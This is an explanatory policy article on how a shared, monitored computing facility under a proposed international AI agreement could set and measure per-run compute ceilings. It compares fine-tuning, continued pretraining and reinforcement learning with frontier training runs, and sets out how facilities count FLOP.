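# Choosing per-run compute ceilings that separate fine-tuning from frontier training

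## What is a per-run compute ceiling, and why would a shared facility set one?

A per-run compute ceiling is a stated limit on how much computation one AI training job may use. Training a model means running a learning procedure over large amounts of data on specialised chips. Adapting an existing model to a narrow task can take an afternoon on a few chips, while building one of the most capable general-purpose models takes several months on tens of thousands. A ceiling set between these two levels allows the first kind of job and blocks the second.

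The rule is part of a proposed international agreement. Nations would stop training new frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. They would put their AI chips under common monitoring and share a computing facility for the work the agreement still allows. No such facility operates under a cap today, and no international cap exists.

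A compute cap was already the main provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti helped to write. A much fuller version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation whose staff regard artificial superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that forbids training above a set amount of computation and restricts research into better algorithms. People could go on using existing models, but any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an NVIDIA data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

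Scher and colleagues ask for monitored facilities, which need not be jointly owned. The case for sharing one is that countries with few chips of their own need a reason to sign, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likewise treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive in each of his four scenarios, but he includes frontier training among the uses members would want the chips for. A cap rules out that use, so the facility has to attract members by offering chips for science and for adapting and running existing models. Countries would have little reason to join if it refused most of that work.

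Pooling chips does not by itself imply any limit on their use. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), for example, sets out how mid-sized economies could combine their computing power to build competitive frontier models. But shared computing power can raise security concerns, as *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* acknowledges of some forms of benefit sharing. A member that received chips for cancer research could use them to train a frontier model unless the operator had some way of telling the two jobs apart, which the ceiling is meant to provide.

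The politics are unfavourable for now. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their agreement, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says international proposals of this kind are at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that by mid-September President Trump had rejected a slowdown, and that the executive who had proposed one had conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

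### What the ceiling counts

A per-run compute ceiling is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format AI chips use. The ceiling limits the total FLOP a job uses, however many chips it runs on and however long it takes. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at full speed it performs roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

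A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A training run is any computation that changes those numbers by learning. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns general patterns from very large datasets. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset to adapt the model to a task or field) and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. The model that a fine-tuning job starts from is its base model. Inference means using a trained model to produce answers. It doesn't change the parameters, so a training ceiling doesn't apply to it, however much computation it takes.

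A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run in advance. Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the chips first run the model forward to make a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. They then work backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

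training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Pretraining a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One H100 at peak speed would finish in about 34 hours, though real jobs run slower than peak. If a hospital then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of medical text, the same formula gives 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is 200 times less. That figure excludes the compute someone else already used to pretrain the base model.

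The formula fits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters are counted. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the formula against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a detailed calculation that included the extra work required by long passages of text gave 4.06 × 10²⁵. This gap of about 6% hardly matters when the limits under discussion differ by factors of ten.

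### Why sort jobs by compute

A facility has to decide whether to accept a job before it allocates the chips, and compute is one of the few relevant quantities anyone can know at that point. An applicant who has chosen a model design and a dataset can calculate the FLOP from the formula above. Developers of large models already make such estimates because the runs are expensive. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute as a regulatory measure.

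Outsiders can also check the figure, because a data centre's operator knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's code or data. Ansari adds that governments can deny people access to chips, which is much harder to do with an algorithm or a finished model. The 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft relies on this control over chips. By MIRI's calculation, a cluster of that size would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which the draft forbids training, so anyone who wants to train faster has to use a monitored facility.

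Compute is useful for sorting training runs only if it is related to what a model can do. The evidence that it is comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's error at predicting text falls regularly as pretraining compute increases. Lower error tends to bring better performance on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm through misuse or failure. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is imperfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk, but they defend it partly because it is hard to game. A developer can tune a model to score badly on a particular test without making it much weaker, but using less compute with the same method does weaken the model.

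A run's cost also rises with its compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. A limit in that range would not affect most university groups and small firms.

Hooker disputes the link between compute and risk, which her essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) describes as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She points to small models that beat far larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because they are based on parameter counts, and a small model trained on many tokens can use as much compute as a large one trained on few. Her more direct evidence is that cleaner data lets a developer reach the same performance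 with less training, and that techniques applied after pretraining add capability for little extra computation. She also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can show that a given threshold is the right one.

Part of Hooker's objection has grown stronger since she noted that extra computation at the time of use can raise what a model can do. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have made this a standard technique. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that the whole approach is in danger if a developer can amplify a model from below the threshold until it matches models from above it. The amplification has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute without substantial further research. Barnett (2026), in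 *The Closing Window*, adds that if dangerous amplification takes a great deal of computation, it may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. A shared facility would be such a cluster, but its operator would then have to watch inference as well as training.

A compute ceiling can be applied before a model is trained. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that capabilities become known only after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous model. Hooker's proposal to replace the single number with an index of several performance measures has this problem. Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft agreement, explains that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The files for the largest downloadable models come to about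 one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and no state could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. The case for a crude measure that works beforehand is much weaker for anyone who doubts that a single training run could produce such a dangerous model.

### Reporting thresholds and ceilings

A per-run compute ceiling prohibits any training run that would use more than a set amount of compute. Most of the argument over compute has concerned reporting thresholds, which are milder because they impose duties on developers without limiting the size of the models they train. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required notification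 and the sharing of safety test results above 10²⁶ FLOP.

The two instruments can work together. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow anyone to train below 10²² FLOP without asking permission. Between those thresholds, developers would have to declare a run, obtain approval and accept monitoring, so a reviewer can consider a job's purpose as well as its size.

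Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds does not easily justify a ceiling. They want a threshold to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, and they say compute alone should generally not determine what developers must ultimately do. They accept a precautionary measure based on compute if regulators can lift it once it proves unnecessary. But a ceiling prevents the model from being trained, so nobody can examine it and show that the refusal was unnecessary. Heim and Koessler also hold that, other things being equal, a stricter requirement calls for a higher threshold. Scher and colleagues at MIRI do the opposite, setting their ban at a tenth of the compute at which the EU starts to require only paperwork. The two sides fear different consequences from setting the number too high. A European regulator would miss some models it wanted to inspect, while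 the MIRI team thinks the mistake could lead to human extinction.

Time also affects reporting thresholds and ceilings differently. As developers build larger models, a fixed reporting threshold catches more of them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects, on its median estimate, that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and warns that the number could overwhelm regulators. If a ceiling works, no models exceed it, so the facility would instead see more applications just under the limit and more requests for exemptions.

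### The two errors

A ceiling can block useful work. An operator cannot tell a job's purpose from its FLOP count, so a large protein or weather model may exceed the ceiling even though it could never write a computer virus or plan anything. Scher and colleagues' draft provides special exemptions for such cases, and MIRI names safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates. Each exemption requires the operator to verify more than a FLOP count, and gives applicants a reason to describe their work in the approved terms.

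A ceiling can also allow dangerous work. With better data or algorithms, a team may achieve in a permitted run a capability that used to require a run above the ceiling. In the lowest published estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. A team may also start from a strong base model and add the capabilities that model lacks. MIRI acknowledges that its own limit is a gamble, because it assumes that 10²⁴ FLOP, with the methods available when the agreement begins, is too little to produce superintelligence.

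MIRI would rather refuse a useful job than allow a dangerous one, so it sets its limit well below today's frontier. A scientist whose job is refused can appeal, shrink the model, or wait for a revised limit, while a dangerous model that has escaped may be impossible to recall. This reasoning is strong if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, but it underestimates the harm of refusal if the refused job would have led to a medicine, or if enough refusals persuade members to leave and build their own clusters. Raising the limit reduces mistaken refusals but lets through more dangerous jobs, unless the largest job worth allowing is much smaller than the smallest job worth forbidding. Researchers can measure the size of useful jobs, but nobody yet knows how small a dangerous one could be.

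## How would a facility measure a job's operations, and what do public facilities allow today?

An operator can calculate a job's operations from the model's size and training data, or from the chips the job used and how long it used them. Both methods count the same operations and should agree, but each depends on a figure that the operator may have to accept without verification.

### Counting from the model

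The rule of six operations per parameter per token does not suit every job. People who fine-tune a model often freeze most of its parameters and train the rest. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for a frozen parameter, because the chips skip the two that would work out how to change it. The rule gives too low a figure for image models that reuse the same parameters across many parts of a picture, because their compute also depends on the size of the picture.

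The applicant also has to be honest, because an operator who sees only an application form cannot tell whether a model has 8 billion or 80 billion parameters.

### Counting from the chips

A facility controls its own chips, so it can also calculate:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory, and some calculations cannot begin until others finish. Erben and colleagues say it usually ranges from 20% to 60% when training language models.

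That range greatly affects estimates of how long a job will take. Scher and colleagues at MIRI calculate that 16 H100s would take around a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which their draft requires approval. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the estimate is right if the chips run at full speed (7.3 days). At 40% utilisation the same job takes about 18 days, and at 20% nearly 37.

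Supercomputing centres usually measure use in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common type of AI chip, used for one hour. An H100 performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour at peak speed, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ at 40% utilisation. At that utilisation, an allocation of 50,000 H100-hours provides about 7 × 10²² FLOP.

### Where the counts diverge

Suppose a team trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using 64 H100s at 40% utilisation. The rule of six gives 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The job takes about 105 hours, or 6,740 GPU-hours, and an operator who multiplied those GPU-hours by peak speed would record 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. The two results fall on either side of the 10²² threshold in MIRI's draft, so whether the team needed approval would depend on how the operator counted.

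Utilisation explains that whole gap, but real jobs have others. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they repeat the entire forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token, a third more than the rule's six. Reinforcement learning can add much more, because the model must generate attempts before learning from them. A count from the chips includes this extra work whether or not it should count towards the ceiling, while a count from the model includes only what the applicant listed.

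Erben and colleagues compared the methods on models whose developers had published enough detail and found similar totals. They also cite earlier work in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two. A twofold error is small compared with the tenfold steps between most thresholds, but it matters when an applicant has designed a job to fit just under a limit.

The comparison can also be circular. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens a job processes per second by the operations the rule assigns to each token, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. If an operator puts that figure into the chip formula, time and peak speed cancel out and the result is the rule of six again. The chips provide an independent check only if the utilisation figure comes from somewhere else, such as their built-in performance counters or a benchmark the operator ran. The "GPU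 utilisation" on a standard monitoring screen is not a substitute, because it usually shows the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all and can show close to 100% while the chip runs at 40% of its peak.

Erben and colleagues prefer the count from the chips for regulation, because it is simple, works for any training method and lets developers keep their designs private. A shared facility could use both methods, taking a forecast from the application and then metering the job as it runs. It would need to stop the job after a set number of operations rather than a set number of hours. Otherwise an applicant could forecast 20% utilisation, receive chip-hours based on that forecast, tune the code to reach 50%, and get two and a half times the approved compute.

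### Why the number format matters

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Erben and colleagues note that 8-bit arithmetic typically runs about twice as fast as 16-bit. If a chip also supports 4-bit arithmetic and its speed doubles again, it runs four times as fast as it does at 16-bit. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, and rounding errors can make training unstable. In 2025, Erben and colleagues still described 16-bit as the industry standard, at least among developers who publish their methods, and 8-bit as promising.

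An operator therefore cannot convert hours into FLOP without knowing the number format. MIRI's estimate of a week for 16 H100s requires a realistic utilisation of about 50% if the job runs in 8-bit arithmetic, but perfect utilisation, which nobody achieves, if it runs in 16-bit.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, signatories would count either the 16-bit equivalent of a job's operations or the actual number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher. The definition doesn't specify the conversion, but the draft measures chip capacity by weighting each operation by the bit length of its numbers, and the same weighting would work here. A job that performs 10²² operations in 8-bit arithmetic would then have a 16-bit equivalent of 5 × 10²¹, so the actual count of 10²² would apply. If the job used 32-bit arithmetic, its 16-bit equivalent of 2 × 10²² would apply. Using low precision therefore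 wouldn't lower a job's count, but using more than 16 bits would raise it, which would disadvantage scientific models that need 32-bit training.

The rule does not slow the chips down. Sixteen H100s have the same weighted capacity in either format, so the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters stays at 16 chips. But a cluster of that size running 8-bit arithmetic at full speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about one year, rather than the two years MIRI calculated.

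Erben and colleagues treat very low precision differently. BitNet is a model design that uses 1-bit numbers for most of its parameters. On their figures, its operations use about 38 times less energy than 16-bit ones, and they suggest that the factor in the rule of six could fall as low as 0.16 for large models of this kind. An applicant could then enter a job of 10²³ FLOP as 2.6 × 10²¹. This reduction is hard to justify for a ceiling, because it reflects lower energy use per operation rather than fewer operations. A facility that accepted it would in effect raise the limit 38-fold for anyone who could train this way.

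Many jobs mix number formats. Where an operator cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest format in use and its higher peak speed, even though this may overstate the total. A facility could go further and count every H100-hour at the full 8-bit peak. No job on those chips could then exceed the ceiling, and the operator would not have to inspect any code. This would restrict ordinary users, since a 16-bit job at 40% utilisation would have to stop after only a fifth of the FLOP that the ceiling nominally allowed.

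### What public facilities allow today

Public facilities ration hours and set no limits in FLOP. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, offers time for AI work through a network of centres called AI Factories. *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a guide from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, lists the classes of access. The UK's AI Research Resource mainly offers time on Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 NVIDIA chips of the H100 generation. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* sets out three routes to getting time there. In the United States, the Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards time on Frontier and Aurora, among the largest supercomputers open to scientists.

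The conversions in the table assume 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and a project that spends its whole allocation on training. They treat a GPU-hour as an hour on an H100, and a EuroHPC node (one of the computers that make up a supercomputer) as four H100s. A Frontier node has four AMD chips with a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Programme and class | Allocation | Approximate FLOP |
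|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground | up to 5,000 GPU-hours | 7 × 10²¹ |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1.4 × 10²² to 7 × 10²² |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 1.1 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²³ |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | 7 × 10²² to 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| UK Gateway | up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 1.4 × 10²² |
| UK Rapid Access | up to 20,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 × 10²² |
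| UK AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 7 × 10²² to 2 × 10²⁴ |
| INCITE, on Frontier | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three, mostly because facilities use different chips. Several EuroHPC machines use the older NVIDIA A100, which has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so 50,000 GPU-hours there amounts to about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP instead of 7 × 10²². A limit in GPU-hours also loosens whenever a centre buys faster chips, so a safety ceiling would have to be written in FLOP.

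Allocations from the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, are harder to convert into FLOP. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* stated that resource requests had no defined upper limits. The programme later added small start-up awards, which are capped and arrive within two weeks, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). For larger projects, the practical limit is the hardware. Vista in Texas, one of the biggest machines in the programme, has 608 H100-generation chips. In the unlikely event that a project obtained all of them for a year, it could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

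*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts the capacity of the whole NAIRR programme at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or roughly 5,000 H100s. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the same capacity would be about 3,800 H100s. NVIDIA sells versions of the H100 with different peak speeds, so a facility has to choose one reference speed before converting between H100s and FLOP/s. Running for a full year at 40% utilisation, the programme would perform about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

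### Limits made for sharing

Public agencies set these limits because they have too few chips for everyone who wants them. Nagar and Eaves attribute the programmes to the cost of AI chips, which universities and other producers of public goods cannot afford in large numbers. UKRI, the UK's research funding agency, says in its *AI open access call* (2026) that its usage quotas are meant to ensure "predictable and fair access for all users". The call had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, which six projects at the maximum of 1.4 million each would have exhausted.

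Some rules meant to share computing time fairly would make little sense for safety. The UKRI call accepts any number of applications from one organisation, so a university could win several large awards at once. It also chooses partly at random among strong proposals. INCITE discourages small requests and sends many of those below 20% of its average award to other programmes. It has no firm maximum, but applicants who want more than 2 million node-hours must justify the amount and discuss it with the programme's managers.

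EuroHPC already reviews larger requests more carefully. It approves Playground requests within two working days after checking eligibility and technical feasibility, and takes four for Fast Lane. For Large Scale proposals, it also assesses innovation and impact. A facility under a compute cap could keep this structure and add safety questions to the larger classes, although MIRI's draft goes much further than any current programme. Its inspectors would want all the training code and access to all the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP.

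The classes provide useful but limited evidence of ordinary demand. Playground is the only one in the table that stays below 10²² FLOP. Most of the others fall largely between 10²² and 10²⁴, where MIRI's draft would require approval, and the largest awards exceed 10²⁴, the level at which it would forbid training. However, these are project budgets, and a project normally divides its hours among many experiments, so the largest single run is smaller. Much of the INCITE time also goes to simulations that train no model.

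Average awards are more informative than maximums. *EuroHPC AI Factories* (Axner, 2026) reports that EuroHPC has awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, or about 62,000 each. If every node held four A100s, the average project could perform about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but the actual average is probably lower because many of the nodes have no AI chips. Some legitimate projects need more. A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory received 200,000 node-hours on Frontier, equivalent to about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, to develop clinical language models for public health surveillance.

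Even the average awards reflect what agencies were willing to give. Time on EuroHPC machines is free, and EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* warns applicants that high demand may make parts of some machines unavailable. Scientists might well use larger allocations if they could get them, so a facility should not treat current awards as the most that science needs.

### What an operator can already see

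Every large facility uses a scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs and records which account ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. These records are enough to calculate the most operations a job could have performed. To estimate the actual number, Erben and colleagues would require utilisation logs for the whole run and the chips' peak speed in the format used. They would accept averages from the largest clusters, because with 100,000 chips hardware fails about every half hour and the individual logs become unmanageable. Current tools cannot measure utilisation separately for programs that share a chip, so a facility that wanted reliable counts would give each chip to one job at a time. It would also have to add up the counts from all the jobs in a training run, because supercomputers commonly stop a job after a day or two and record a long run as several shorter jobs.

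Applications provide much of the remaining information. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tells applicants to describe their models, datasets and method of dividing work among chips, and to show how they calculated the hours. It recommends small test runs to support the estimate. Under UKRI's *AIRR Innovator route*, an earlier UK scheme, projects without a previous trial award received their full hours only after showing in the first month that their plans were feasible. A facility with a compute ceiling could use such a trial to measure utilisation itself, then compare the full run with the forecast.

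Power logs are less useful. They show when chips were busy and could expose work kept out of the scheduler's records, but they reveal little about what the work was. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider it difficult to classify jobs from power use when a state is trying to hide one. They think it would be easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because inspectors could then learn how known jobs use power. The operator of a shared facility could make that access a condition of use.

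Scher and Thiergart also describe compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs. The operator has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, or less than six days on all of Isambard-AI. To rule out a single hidden run of that size over a year, Isambard-AI's operators would have to account for more than 98% of its chip-hours.

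## How far apart are fine-tuning and frontier training in compute?

An ordinary fine-tuning job uses about a million times less compute than the largest known frontier training run. A project that teaches a model a new language uses a few thousand times less. But the largest known adaptation job probably used more compute than DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, needed to train a near-frontier model from scratch.

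### The largest training runs

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimated that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That run produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval fourfold to sixfold), or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers achieved this by using more chips, better chips and longer runs. Longer runs contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop lengthening them.

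The Grok 4 figure could easily be too high. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. At peak 16-bit speed, that many hours would provide 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the compute and hours estimates agree only if xAI achieved 57% utilisation, near the top of the usual range. At 40%, the run would have used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both estimates depend on public statements by xAI, which are often vague.

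Most developers of closed models publish even less. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use when answering. Its mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP therefore includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 without compute estimates.

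Grok 4's record is also old for this field. If the fivefold trend had continued from July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could finish such a run in just over three months at 40% utilisation. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could already complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month. Developers could have carried out larger runs than Grok 4's without announcing them.

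A ceiling has to stop the smallest run that yields a frontier model, though, and that run may be far smaller than Grok 4's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Since GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, most of them stayed below roughly 6 × 10²⁵. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. Had OpenAI kept to its earlier pattern of scaling each generation about a hundredfold, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

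DeepSeek used much less compute. It pretrained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then turned it into a reasoning model, R1, with about 6 × 10²³ more. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes R1's benchmark scores as very similar to those of o1, which was among the strongest models when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Judged by benchmark scores, then, frontier-level models in 2025 used anywhere from under 4 × 10²⁴ to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of more than 100.

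These figures cover only the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A team that already knew which methods worked could skip much of this, so a developer's total spending is a poor guide to what a later imitator would need.

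### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning uses the least compute of the common ways to adapt a model. In its best-known form, LoRA, a developer freezes the model's original parameters and trains a much smaller set of new ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) is a typical academic example. It used LoRA on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and each run took 8 to 24 hours on a single A100. At 40% utilisation, that is at most about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The many experiments added later, some with a model of 8 billion parameters, took about 4,200 GPU-hours altogether, or roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, including exploratory runs.

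LoRA saves a great deal of memory but not much arithmetic, because each frozen parameter still costs four operations per token instead of six. For a dense model with 70 billion parameters and a dataset of 1 billion tokens, LoRA would take about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, would take:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 300 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or less than a day on 16 chips. Most fine-tuning takes little compute because the datasets are small, whichever method a developer uses. A billion tokens is around 750 million words of English, and many fine-tuning datasets are far smaller. Meta used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, about 15,000 times as much as this fine-tuning job would need.

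Compute grows in proportion to the number of training tokens. The same 70-billion-parameter model would reach 10²² FLOP after about 24 billion tokens, 10²³ after 240 billion, and 10²⁴ after 2.4 trillion. A hospital or law firm is unlikely to own 240 billion tokens of text, which is more than thirty times the length of English Wikipedia. An applicant who proposes to fine-tune on that much data is trying to teach the model a great deal it doesn't know.

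### Continued pretraining

Some applicants will have good reasons to want that. A model that has seen little Tamil or Marathi cannot learn them from a few thousand examples, so its developers resume pretraining on a large amount of new text. Governments and companies that want models for their own languages are doing a lot of this work.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the chip time for one such project, which focused on Indian languages. The main phase covered 974 billion tokens and took about 25,000 hours on NVIDIA H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Later phases, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, brought the total to about 53,000 hours. At 40% utilisation, the whole project used about 7.6 × 10²² FLOP. A dense model with 70 billion parameters would have needed 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the main phase alone. The Indic model needed much less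 compute because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Its supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, took about 17,000 hours, or 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than twice the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval. The figures leave out discarded runs, retries and experimental branches, so the developers used more compute in total.

*Thomson* (2026), which describes further training of frontier models for "sovereign AI", reports similar amounts under the EU's hardware-based method of counting compute. The larger model took 87,842 hours on NVIDIA B200s and the smaller one 35,207. A B200 has a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the larger job would amount to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation, or 7 × 10²² at 10%. This wide range is realistic because the project included reinforcement learning, which often leaves chips idle.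 The developers also set aside 32 B200s in each reinforcement-learning stage just to score the model's answers. An earlier stage of the project, meant to realign the model's values, took only 210 hours.

These adaptation projects overlap in compute with complete training runs. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch with 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than the Indic project used to adapt an existing model. Any compute ceiling that allows the Indic project would therefore also allow EngGPT2. A facility would have little safety reason to refuse either, since both used several thousand times less compute than Grok 4.

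### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding exercises, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, for a total of about eight.

This accounts for Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The model generated roughly 2 trillion tokens during its reinforcement learning, and it uses 37 billion parameters for each token:

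8 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

That is 20% of the compute DeepSeek used for pretraining, and it would have cost about $1 million. NVIDIA used 140,000 H100-hours for the same stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts to 1–1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly what a modest fine-tuning job uses. Both models score well on benchmarks, and NVIDIA's is comparable to R1. But both companies first fine-tuned their models on reasoning examples written by other companies' models, so the models needed less reinforcement learning.

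Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has gone much further. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It continued the model's pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated versions of real programming sessions. Cursor used the same method for Composer 2.5, and its *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the compute behind that model went into Cursor's own additional training. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* attributes 7.5% to the original Kimi K2 and another 7.5% to the upgrade to K2.5.

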